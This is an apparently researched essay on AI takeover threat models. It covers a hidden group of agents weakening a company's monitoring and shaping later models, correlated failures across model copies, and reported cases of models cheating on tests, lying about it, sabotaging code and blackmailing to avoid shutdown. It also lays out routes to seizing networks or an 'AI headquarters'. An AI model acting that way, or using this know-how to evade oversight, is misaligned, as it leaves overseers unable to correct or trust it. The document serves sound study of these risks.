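Selection would be more worrying if a group could shape its successors. Cotra, quoted on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, imagines a hidden group inside an AI company that draws in newer models, tries to align them with its interests, and weakens the company's monitoring. Models could also influence their successors more slowly, because future models will probably learn about the July case from their training data. Anderson doesn't expect a large effect from that alone, but thinks repeated incidents could strengthen the habit with each generation. Developers also select, usually against such behaviour. Anthropic is removing training environments that reward bad behaviour and now tests its models on a task that they can't solve within the rules. This helps if the tests find the behaviour, but tests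 that miss it will favour models that hide it well.

Of the three mechanisms, the July case most directly supports formation, though the evidence applies more to agents that are stuck than to ambitious ones. Drift and selection could plausibly make a group's aims grow, but nobody has yet seen either do so.

### A sudden turn without a long-held plan

Cooperative AI points out that a large group of AI models could become dangerous even if none of them secretly holds the same aim for months and waits for its chance, as the AI does in many older accounts of takeover. Context-dependent misalignment appears only in certain situations, but copies of the same model tend to react to a situation in the same way. If thousands of copies encounter such a situation at once, they could all turn on their overseers, even though none had planned to the day before.

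Misbehaviour could spread from agent to agent, as it did in Vaid's experiments, or the same input could trigger it separately in many copies of a model. Suppose most of an AI company's agents work on one shared codebase, and somebody adds a file that happens to make the model treat its overseers as enemies. Every copy that reads the file may react the same way, even if the copies exchange no messages.

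Such a failure would be hard to detect in advance. Suppose there are 10,000 copies, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of going wrong on any given day. If the failures are independent, about ten copies go wrong each day, and staff can catch and study them. If all the copies share one trigger, nothing happens on most days, and then all 10,000 go wrong together. The average is ten a day in both cases, but a company that watched the second group for a year would have a 69% chance of seeing no failures.

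Companies sometimes argue that a model is safe because it shows no steady, hidden aim. Anderson notes that this evidence does not rule out a sudden turn. He recommends using a different model to monitor a group of agents, ideally one from a different family, so that the same trigger is less likely to affect both the monitor and the agents.

A sudden turn would still be a poor start for a takeover, because the copies would have no stockpile of money or stolen computers, and their new aim might vanish when the situation changed or their runs ended. Anderson himself considers correlated failures less dangerous than a conspiracy of agents that had planned ahead. A short episode would be more dangerous if its effects lasted. For example, agents that help train the next model could sabotage it in a single afternoon, and the damage would remain after the agents had returned to normal.

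### What cheating does and does not reveal

No test directly measures how much an AI wants power, but several measure how often it cheats. The security company Gray Swan launched one, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space on a shared system, deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

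OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0%, so rates can also vary widely within one company. These differences suggest developers can greatly reduce cheating.

The rates don't show which models want power most. The agent that deleted the file found an easy way to finish its job and may not have wanted anything beyond that. In the takeover argument, power-seeking means gaining resources or influence for use beyond the task. An AI with a long-term plan might even cheat less than others, because getting caught cheating over disk space would hurt its chances of carrying out the plan. The low scores are a good sign for everyday reliability, but much weaker evidence that a model has no larger aims. Some models can also tell when they are being tested, as Amodei reports of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

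Cheating also depends heavily on instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on security tasks and found that strict warnings cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, the warnings made four models cheat more, and some cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure. A model with a fixed aim that held in every situation would probably not respond so strongly to a few sentences. Lying about cheating is more troubling, because oversight depends on honest answers. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five advanced models it tested cheated on security tasks and that most would not admit it when asked.

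Even petty cheating by a model may signal worse to come when the stakes are higher, a view quoted in the headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. An earlier Anthropic experiment supports this view. Researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat and then trained it on real programming tasks. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model learned to cheat, but also began to consider harmful goals and to cooperate with imagined criminals.

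Amodei's explanation is that the model, having cheated after being told not to, concluded that it must be a "bad person" and behaved worse in other ways as a result. When the researchers instead invited it to cheat because this would help them understand the training environment, the wider bad behaviour went away. A model that had simply learned that power is useful would have had no reason to change when cheating was allowed.

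The closest match to the classic argument comes from experiments in 2025, in which models from several companies blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) adds cases in which models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled material and coached whistleblowers. It is hard to explain all these cases by a single drive for power. They look more like different flaws that appear in different situations, and some of those flaws would be dangerous in a system with enough copies and access.

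## How such a system could defeat humanity

A system that wanted control would have to take it from the people who run the data centres, power stations and armies. Lacking a body would be less of a handicap than it sounds. Amodei describes powerful AI as able to do whatever a person can do remotely, including giving people instructions, ordering materials and directing experiments. Karnofsky, on Cold Takes, compares such a system to a vast population of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. Most governments would worry about such a population even if none of its members could ever reach Earth.

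Researchers have described several ways such a system might defeat humanity. The four below differ mainly in how much of the work people do for the AI.

| Route | What it needs | What could stop it | Closest evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning by numbers | A huge population of copies and a base that people can't shut down | Shutting down data centres before the base is secure | Enough chips for many millions of agents, but no secure base |
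| Growing inside an AI company | A hidden group that lasts long enough to shape later models | Finding the group early | Secret groups of agents, but no sign that one has shaped a later model |
| Seizing computer networks | Breaking into very different systems and keeping control of them | Varied technology, the cost of chips, disconnection | Break-ins to a well-protected simulated network |
| Gradual disempowerment | People who keep handing over work and decisions | Laws and institutions that keep people in charge | Agents doing more of the work, with people still setting priorities |

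### Winning by numbers

In Karnofsky's scenario, a company builds human-level AI and runs hundreds of millions of copies because they earn money. Other companies adopt them, and AI gradually takes part in corporate decisions and in running cars, robots and perhaps military drones. The copies behave well for nearly all of this time. Karnofsky compares them to a population that hates its government but doesn't revolt until it sees a chance to win by acting together.

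Most of the copies would run in a limited number of data centres, which people could unplug or bomb. The copies would therefore need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a place where they could run servers and factories without interference. Human allies could rent the property, so that it would officially belong to people. Some allies might want money, while others might act under threat or believe a promise of good treatment after the takeover. The copies could also stay on their company's servers and fake the records of what they were doing. Once the base could do enough damage, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

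Karnofsky thought a modest amount of property could house a huge population of AIs, but that looks doubtful with today's chips. Based on Epoch AI's figures for long jobs, each chip can run about four agents, so a million agents would need about 240,000 chips. Each chip draws a kilowatt or more with cooling, so the base would use as much electricity as 200,000 American homes. People would notice it, although they might mistake it for an ordinary data centre. Ten thousand agents would need only about 2,400 chips and would be much easier to hide, but they would be too few to have an advantage in numbers. Better chips will make it easier to hide a given number of agents, but larger populations will still be harder to hide than smaller ones.

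The scenario also leaves out most of the politics. Governments would see human-level AI coming and might regard a rival's monopoly on it as a threat to their survival. They could compete for chips and energy, sabotage each other's projects or put the first copies to work on weapons instead of commercial research. This might stop any one population of AIs from growing as large as the scenario assumes. It could also help the AIs, because a fortified national laboratory with its own power supply would give them a ready-made headquarters.

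A company also could not easily put hundreds of millions of new workers to use within a year. Somebody has to divide up the work, and drug trials and prototypes take time however many researchers there are. These delays would slow the copies' efforts to earn money and develop weapons, but they would not make a takeover impossible. Far fewer copies might be enough if they controlled the right systems.

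Karnofsky expected some warning signs but doubted that people would respond in time, because revolts can spread quickly once the rebels think they can win. He also thought that building only a few AIs might be even more dangerous, since one escaped AI could copy itself with little competition for server space. This second argument assumes that the world would still have plenty of spare chips, and limiting chips as well as copies would make it harder for an escaped AI to multiply.

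### Growing inside an AI company

On Cotra's path, the AI models don't need secret property of their own, because the company supplies the computers. Once a hidden group of models has weakened the company's monitoring and begun to recruit newer models, it only has to last while the company keeps buying chips and training better models. As the company hands over more of its work, the group gains control of the company's operations and of the design of later models. Governments and armies also come to depend on the same models. The group has to use force only at the end, when the models may already be running much of the armed forces.

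The group is weakest at the start. Suppose the company has a 2% chance of discovering the group in any given week. The group then has about a 35% chance of staying undetected for a year and a 4% chance for three years. But if it cuts the weekly risk to 0.2% after six months by corrupting the monitoring, its chance of staying undetected for three years rises to about 46%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it matters to have monitoring that the agents can't reach. A company could, for example, have people check its computing bills against the work it ordered, using records on a separate system.

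A secret group of models may find it harder to control later models than to hide. The company's own researchers can't reliably give a model the aims they want, and the group would have the same problem without being able to run large experiments openly. A more capable successor might ignore the group or report it. But the group might not have to change its successors much if the company's usual training already produced models inclined to cooperate with the group.

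There is good evidence that agents can coordinate for a long time before the public finds out. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) describes agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems and turned a nearly abandoned German programmers' wiki into a meeting place. They left about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names, traded answers and shared ways around their restrictions. Researchers later found at least ten more websites that OpenAI agents had used this way. Researchers also linked the agents to hundreds of malicious packages uploaded in May to RubyGems, a library of shared software, though RubyGems had not confirmed this by mid-September, according to DoNews' *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026).

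Agents taking this path would need to be able to corrupt shared software. The AI Security Institute found in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. None of this evidence shows agents trying to control a company. The agents on the wiki were swapping answers, and the simulations tested what a model does when it has the opportunity, not whether it would hide for years.

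Companies are also adding obstacles. Amodei has promised outside safety evaluators permanent access to Anthropic on the same terms as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has promised the same. These evaluators could be a valuable check if they bring their own tools, but a much weaker one if they rely on the company's AI to read its records, as the July investigators largely did. Governments can make the last step harder by keeping human crews and using software from several suppliers. This would slow them down, and a country that feared falling behind might decide against it.

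### Seizing computer networks

Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on September 12, 2026, urged AI companies to slow down. He warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one in July could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". In the passage that Franzen quotes, he put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expected it to grow if AI became more powerful without adequate safeguards. People who cite this forecast of economic disaster as a forecast of human extinction are adding their own steps to his argument.

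A botnet is a network of hijacked devices that follow a remote operator's commands. DoNews reports that in March 2026 the United States, Germany and Canada acted against four botnets that had together infected more than 3 million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers. Criminals rented out the botnets for attacks that flood websites with traffic. Though large, these botnets included only a small fraction of the billions of devices connected to the internet.

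*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports that security experts doubted Amodei's forecast. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify called a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible and very expensive, because the internet runs on so many different networks and technologies. She also asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of Expel called a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that such predictions skip the steps between the idea and reality, and Amodei had indeed given few details.

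Others thought a swarm could do enormous harm without controlling everything. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel said that persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage, and that breaking into a few widely used software suppliers would be enough to affect the whole world. This answers part of Dhamani's objection, because although networks differ, many use the same software. A swarm that corrupted one popular package could reach thousands of companies at once, but not all of them. Keeping control after people noticed would also be harder than getting in.

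Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, pointed to the cost of running the agents. An ordinary botnet costs its operator almost nothing once the devices are infected, while an AI swarm needs powerful chips. If the swarm uses a commercial model, the company providing the model can monitor the swarm and cut it off. If it uses a model that anyone can download, somebody still has to pay for the computing. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet." Hijacked cameras and routers would not help the swarm much, since they are far too weak to run an advanced model. They could relay its traffic, but the model would have to run in data centres.

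A company's power to cut off its own model offers only temporary protection if others can soon run something similar, and a swarm might also steal computing power. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills, down from six to ten months in 2025. The AI Security Institute, which measured the gap, cautioned that downloadable models might not match the more recent jumps by closed models as quickly.

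The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) provides the best evidence of how well AI can break into networks. Zero Energy is the hardest simulated company network the institute has built. It is better protected than earlier simulations, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. Both OpenAI models compromised it in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. No model had completed an attack on even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

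The test was easier than a real attack in some important ways. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was watching the network, and a setup mistake gave the models a head start. The fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. Even at ten times that price, a million similar break-ins would cost $500 million, which a large company or a state could afford. The cost Lee points to therefore offers less protection than it seems to, unless alert defenders raise it a great deal. Nobody has published a test of these models against a good security team on such a network.

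Results on real products are more mixed. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular set models challenges on actual software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy ones, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 17%. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". A swarm might be able to cause chaos without breaking into the best-protected systems, but it would probably need to break into them to control armies or the companies that could shut it down.

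Complete control of the internet would not by itself defeat humanity. The swarm could stop payments, disrupt hospitals and threaten worse, which might force governments to give in to some demands. But wrecking the networks would also damage the swarm's own communications and give people an urgent reason to cut power to data centres, though they might struggle to coordinate this without working networks. Seizing networks would be most dangerous as part of another route, for example if a hidden group inside an AI company used it to delay a shutdown.

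### Giving up control without a fight

People could also lose control without being attacked. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI takes over more of these roles, the institutions will have less reason to respond to human wishes. Changes in one area also speed up changes in the others. For example, companies that earn money through AI could spend that money lobbying for laws that let AI do even more.

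Competition could lead people to hand over control even if no AIs collude or want power. A manager who spends ten minutes checking each decision can check 48 in an eight-hour day, while an AI that makes one decision a second makes 86,400 in 24 hours. A company that insists on human approval will lose business to one that doesn't, and countries may face the same pressure with their armies. Each choice to delegate can be sensible, even if nobody would have chosen the overall result.

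States that rely on oil revenue offer a partial comparison. They depend less on their citizens' taxes, and many of them give citizens little say. Norway, however, was a stable democracy before it found oil and has stayed one, so strong institutions can evidently survive when a government comes to depend less on taxpayers. But Norway still needed Norwegians as soldiers, officials and nurses, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about a future in which the state doesn't need people for those jobs either.

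One objection is that people would still own the AI. Shareholders can replace a company's managers without understanding its daily work, and voters can change a law after seeing that it hurts them. The reply is that property and votes count only while courts, police and officials enforce them, and AI may be doing that work too. If the AI obeyed a few owners, most people might lose their power, but humans would still be in charge. For humanity as a whole to lose control, the AI would have to stop obeying people or serve institutions that no one can direct any longer.

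The early stages of this route are the easiest to observe, since companies are already handing work to agents and have strong commercial reasons to continue. The later stages are much more speculative, because delegation would have to continue through many elections, scandals and court cases, and people could object at any point while they still had power. Delegation could also make a sudden takeover easier, because agents that already ran the economy and the army would have much less left to seize.

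### What machines still need from people

On the other three routes, a system depends on people to keep it running. In 2026, a system that killed everybody would soon stop working. Electricity grids need staff to match supply to demand, deliver fuel and repair faults, so most would probably fail within days or weeks. Solar panels could power some data centres for longer, but their pumps and cooling systems would also break down.

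The chips also wear out. Meta's 2024 report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists 220 interruptions caused by faulty chips or their memory during 54 days of training on 16,384 chips. At that rate, about 9% of the chips would cause an interruption in a year. Some of them would work again after a restart, but if 9% were lost each year and nobody replaced them, about 62% would be left after five years and 39% after ten.

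Replacing advanced chips would take much of the world's industry. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips, and three companies supply nearly all of the fast memory. These companies depend on thousands of suppliers of mirrors, chemicals and pumps, as well as on mines, ships and people who know how to fix a machine when its manual is wrong. Even an AI that had read every manual would need some way to do the physical work.

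Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, uses this kind of independence as his test for artificial general intelligence. Coinlive reports that he asks whether AI could carry on civilisation if all humans vanished and it had robot bodies. Today's AI would fail for lack of suitable robots, however well it does computer work. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in factories worldwide in 2024. Most of them repeat a few movements in spaces that engineers have set up for them. More flexible robots are improving quickly, and language models can now control some of them, but nobody has shown robots running and repairing a chip factory without people.

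This bottleneck could shrink within years. If the number of robots doubled every year, it would pass a billion in less than eight years, and if it doubled every six months, in less than four. The supply of factories, metals and motors would limit the pace, and the robots would have to be far more versatile than today's to replace a billion workers. But companies would be building them for profit, and Karnofsky suggests that AIs could put hidden back doors in robots that people thought they controlled.

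An AI system's need for human workers would protect people's lives much better than their control. Every dictator depends on farmers, engineers and soldiers, most of whom cooperate because they need the pay or fear punishment. An AI system could rule the same way while it built machines to replace its subjects. Depending on people also doesn't deter a system that plans badly or doesn't care how long it lasts. It does give a patient system a reason to wait, which would make an early, open attack less likely and leave people more time to notice the system.

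### Whether defences could hold

Buterin thinks even a superintelligent AI might fail to defeat humanity, because people would have better technology too. He made this case in a July 2025 essay criticising *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which one AI system gains control of the world and kills almost everybody in 2030, mainly with engineered diseases. His main complaint was that the leading AI in the scenario gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though doctors there have cured cancer and ageing. Kokotajlo (2025) reproduced the essay and replied to it in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

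Buterin begins with disease. Cleaner indoor air might cut transmission fourfold, tests that quickly tell people they are infected might cut it threefold, and stronger immune defences might cut it by another factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission 18-fold. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so the measures would bring that number down to one or less, and outbreaks would stop growing. Buterin admits that a biological war with AI would still be extremely dangerous. But an attack that might fail halfway is much less attractive to an AI that already has a strong position to lose.

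He expects defenders to win in the end in computer security. An attacker with a better tool for finding flaws has the advantage at first, but once developers have similar tools, they can find the flaws before releasing the software. To counter manipulation, he wants people to have AI on their own devices that acts in their interests and warns them of tricks. A person facing a superhuman persuader would then have help from an AI analyst slightly less capable than the persuader.

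He acknowledges that all this depends on three conditions. The leading AI must not run every police force and army, be able to disable everyone's defences at once, or control public information so thoroughly that nobody prepares. He concludes that concentrating AI in one "safe" project could be a mistake, because it would remove the rivals that might resist if the project's AI were misaligned.

The AI researcher Abram Demski replied that in this scenario the defences would come from AI, and all the best AIs would be on the same side. The AIs could fail to develop air filters or secure software that would hinder a takeover, or supply versions that didn't work. Adding more companies might not help, since they would train their models by similar methods on similar data. Kokotajlo added that defences against hacking and disease would not be enough for a country such as France to survive, because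 it would also have to beat an army of machines built by the United States and China.

Tom Davidson, another commenter, thought people could catch AIs that held back. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for their own list. If the AI missed an excellent idea that the experts found, that would be evidence that it was holding back. Kokotajlo doubted that anybody would act on such evidence. People already disagree about whether AI companies neglect good ideas through bad faith or ordinary priorities, and an AI could use the same ambiguity to conceal its motives. Davidson accepted that a company might not make the effort, but he was still more hopeful. His test would work best for defences that human experts understand well, such as air filters, and worst for inventions that only the AI could make.

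The two also disagreed about how much a lead matters. Kokotajlo feared that honest AIs six months behind the leader would lose. Davidson replied that six months might not be decisive, because a takeover requires factories and equipment that take years to build. That delay favors Davidson's view, at least until robots can build factories quickly.

Events in 2026 support parts of both positions on computer security. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). The Linux project alone had fixed more than a thousand in one month. This is roughly what Buterin predicted. But a fix helps only those who install it, and the NCSC's Dave Chismon argued that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin,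 *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026).

In September, attacks had not yet risen to match the record number of fixes. By late November, the NCSC was seeing "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The attackers were using known weaknesses, so ordinary good practice still protected organisations that followed it. Many don't, so Buterin's better software may arrive long before most of the world uses it.

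In these cases, the attackers were people, and the AI that helped the defenders was not trying to sabotage them. Demski's objection is about a world in which the defenders' AI would be trying to sabotage them. A single honest AI nearly as capable as the leading one could expose the bad defences, if people could tell which AI was honest.

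## Why a defeat is called "game over"

Countries often recover after losing a war, but according to step 5 of the takeover argument, people could not recover if the defences against AI failed. Those who make this claim often use the language of games. According to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024), the MIT physicist Max Tegmark called the competition to build AGI a "suicide race" and borrowed a line from the 1983 film *WarGames*: "The only winning move is not to play."

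### When the game ends

People use "game over" and similar phrases for three different events. Tegmark says humanity loses by building the system. *Keep The Future Human* also treats building it as the defeat, on the grounds that nobody will be able to control superintelligence.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, is more concerned with the moment when people can no longer correct the system. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes his warning of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". He sounded slightly less absolute in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview where he said it "would be hard for humanity to recover".

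The phrase can also mean that people die. Information Age's *Could AI outsmart us and wipe out humanity* uses "game over humanity" and lists a pandemic and a giant meteor as other possible causes.

| The game ends when | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Someone builds the system | Any such system is almost certain to seek control, win and keep it |
| People can no longer correct it | This particular system has won, and people will never regain control |
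| People die | The system kills everyone, or does things that kill everyone as a side effect |

The claim in the top row is the strongest, because it covers systems that nobody has built yet. Some arguments for it leave out a premise. In The Great Simplification's *TGS 184 Connor Leahy Transcript* (2025), the AI researcher Connor Leahy expects that if a more intelligent species wanted our resources, it would win. That may be right, but it doesn't show that the species would want them.

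An argument can look much stronger than it is if "game over" changes meaning partway through. Suppose building the system brings a 50% chance of losing control, and losing control brings a 40% chance of extinction. The chance of extinction is then 20%. A speaker who uses "game over" for building the system, losing control and extinction can offer evidence about losing control, conclude that nobody should build the system, and leave the audience thinking that everyone is sure to die.

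This happens in practice, often without any intent to mislead. Christiano put the chance at "maybe 20 percent" that within a year AI misalignment would stop people from going about life normally, because they were "dead or enslaved" or because of collateral damage. Wilkins (2026) left collateral damage out of the headline, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, although the estimate would also cover someone whose life was disrupted by a long power cut. An expert in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* thinks it could be more likely than not that humanity will be "completely disempowered and go extinct", so readers can't tell how likely disempowerment would be without extinction.

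### Only one try

The best-known argument that the game is over once superintelligence is built comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts an "unprecedented catastrophe" if smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade.

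Yudkowsky and Soares divide history into Before, when AI systems can't take over, and After, when they can. In the first period, developers can let a model fail, find out why and train it again, but a failure in the second may leave nobody able to fix it. Every safety method therefore has to be developed on systems too weak to take over, and has to work the first time it is used on one strong enough to do so.

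The two situations also differ in a way that is hard to test, because a company can give a model a chance to steal a password but can't safely give it a real chance to take over the world. Similarly, a treasurer who has never stolen from the petty cash might behave differently with sole control of a billion dollars and no auditor. If the model can also tell a test from a real opportunity, its good behaviour in tests is even weaker evidence of how it would act if it could take over.

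Having only one try does not by itself make failure likely. Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, points out that a sip from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, since the bottle might contain a deadly poison. Nobody worries, because it almost certainly doesn't. People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time, such as the Moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. Two months before Apollo 11 landed, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lunar module to within about 15 kilometres of the surface.

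The argument therefore also needs the premise that experiments on weaker AI won't teach developers enough. Christiano has complained that Yudkowsky moves from "you have to get it right the first time" to "you can't learn anything beforehand". But Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that people could gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, and his defenders say the question was always whether people would learn *enough*. One of them, commenting on Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), compares the complaint to telling a painter that sales bring in money when the painter asked whether this month's sales would cover the rent.

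That is a fair defence, but it makes the dispute depend on quantities that nobody has measured. Yudkowsky expects that simple, robust ways to align AI exist, but that people won't know them in time. In *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), he compares this to the history of neural networks, which researchers built for decades with a complicated mathematical function before they adopted a much simpler one that worked far better. The single-try argument explains why a failure would do so much harm, but the likelihood of failure depends on how well lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones.

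### Why the winner could stay in control

Bostrom calls a lead large enough to dominate the whole world a *decisive strategic advantage*. A party can have this advantage without using it. From the moment an AI system has it, people are safe only if the system chooses not to take over, which is why Carlsmith places the first critical try there. He distinguishes four forms:

| Who could defeat humanity | What would have to happen | How people could prevent it |
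|---|---|---|
| One AI agent | It tries | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop it |
| A group able to coordinate | All the members needed join in | Rely less on AI to restrain AI, and keep the agents from coordinating |
| Agents acting separately within a short period | Many seek power at nearly the same time | Very difficult, since cutting communication isn't enough |
| Agents acting separately over a long period | Many seek power, perhaps months apart | Correct each case before the next |

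In a multi-model system, the group's advantage matters most, and efforts to stop a single agent could help create it. To restrain one superintelligent agent, people may need other AI agents to guard networks, check its work and run weapons. If only these guards can stop the agent, the agent and its guards might together defeat everyone else. Carlsmith thinks this will be hard to avoid, but it isn't inevitable. The guards might have no private way to reach an agreement, and software that people can verify could do some of the guards' work.

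Karnofsky's point that revolts can spread quickly applies here too. Carlsmith adds that agents might join a rebellion because they would be worse off if it failed, and that a war or natural disaster could give many agents a chance to rebel at once.

Once such a group had won, it would lack many of the weaknesses that bring down human conquerors. Rulers die and their heirs quarrel, soldiers refuse orders, and foreign powers arm rebels. Copies of a model don't grow old, and a group that controlled the world's weapons would need no human soldiers. It could monitor communications and stop people from making chips or training a rival AI. Yudkowsky's essay uses France's Maginot Line as an example of a plan that had to work the first time, and France fell in 1940. France was freed four years later because Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States were fighting Germany, but humanity as a whole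 would have no such allies.

However, the winner might have weaknesses. Its copies could split into factions, spread a damaging update among themselves, or depend for years on human workers who could sabotage them. The argument that defeat would be permanent is strongest if the system no longer needs people and keeps improving while they don't. Rendall and colleagues think the only chance to stop a hostile AI would be before it became superintelligent. They warn that this could give both sides a reason to strike first, even if both would prefer to cooperate.

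### How small risks add up

If a defeat is permanent, a small chance of it each year can become a large one. Let p be the chance in any one year and n the number of years:

chance of defeat within n years = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A 2% risk each year becomes a cumulative risk of about 33% over 20 years (1 − 0.98²⁰) and about 64% over 50 years. Rendall and colleagues apply similar reasoning to nuclear weapons. They call it a statistical near-certainty that deterrence will eventually fail, although states behave as if it will work forever.

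The formula assumes that the risk stays the same and that each year is independent of the others. Neither assumption fits AI well. All the cases below begin with a 2% risk in the first year, but they lead to very different totals:

| Annual risk | Chance of defeat within 20 years |
|---|---|
| Rises by a tenth of its value each year | About 70% |
| Stays at 2% | About 33% |
| Falls by a tenth of its value each year | About 16% |
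| Is either 20% every year (a 10% chance) or zero (a 90% chance) | About 10% |

In the last case, people don't know whether their methods are dangerous, and each safe year gives them a reason to think they aren't. After ten safe years, the chance that the methods are dangerous has fallen from 10% to about 1%. But a safe year is only evidence of safety if a disaster could have happened in it, so years in which no AI could have won are little guide to what will happen once one can.

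The formula is also a poor model if most of the danger comes from a single event, such as switching on the first system that could win. The risk then depends on how well people prepare, so waiting could reduce it if they used the time to prepare.

The same arithmetic can work in people's favour after a defeat. If an AI regime had a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 63% chance of collapsing within a century. The defeat would be permanent only if the yearly chance fell close to zero and stayed there, or if people died out first. A regime that kept getting better at preventing revolts might keep the chance that low, but that requires more than winning one war.

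### Whether failures would come with warnings

Most critics of the single-try argument expect smaller failures first. Samuel Marks of Anthropic has suggested that AI systems may try to deceive people before they can do it well, which would give developers some chances to correct them. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a strategy on this basis. It compares developers to a child bowling for the first time, who will almost certainly miss without bumpers along the gutters. The bumpers would be safeguards that developers build and test so they can notice a misaligned model and change course. Karnofsky's *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, on Cold Takes, calls the risk serious but rejects the view that "we're doomed" if very powerful AI comes soon.

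If each serious failure independently had a one-in-ten chance of being fatal, an average of nine would come before the fatal one. That would be a lot of warning, and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face could count as part of it.

One problem with relying on warnings is that an AI that planned ahead would avoid failing while people could still stop it. Most warnings would therefore come from systems that were careless or bad at planning.

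People also have to act on the warnings. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay recounts that at least two people had described, in classified reports, how a reactor like the one at Chernobyl could explode under the conditions that occurred there. The authorities considered a technical fix too expensive for such a risk, so the manuals instead included an instruction to keep the reactor out of that state. But the control system didn't display the number operators needed to do this, which had to be calculated by a computer in another building. An early warning about AI could similarly lead to a rule that nobody can follow.

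Control also doesn't have to disappear all at once. People could lose one data centre to escaped agents and take it back, or cut off one company's AI while everyone else's kept working. In Carlsmith's example, one agent escapes in one country and another later escapes elsewhere. People may have fully recovered from the first escape if the second comes six months later, but they may not have if it comes within a few days.

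A takeover attempt would also be a first try for the AI. It couldn't rehearse against the real world's armies and governments, and a failed attempt would reveal its intentions. In Yudkowsky's own example, Germany's plan for getting past the Maginot Line also had to work the first time, and it did. So we can't predict which side will win just because each has one try. An AI that could choose when to act would have an advantage, though its uncertainty would be another reason to wait.

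Other critics say there may be no single first try, because AI improves gradually. They argue that by the time one model can defeat humanity, developers will have aligned many slightly weaker ones. They would call the model that defeats humanity the last try rather than the first, because people would not get to build another.

Gradual progress gives people more time to prepare, but it doesn't remove the threshold at which AIs could win. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggests that a try is "more firsty" the less it resembles all previous tries put together. On that view, even the thousandth model in a series could be a first try in the way that matters, if it were the first with a real chance of winning. The objection is strongest if models' behaviour changes as gradually as their ability, and weakest if an opportunity to take over leads them to behave in ways they never have before.

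### A superintelligence that might not kill everyone

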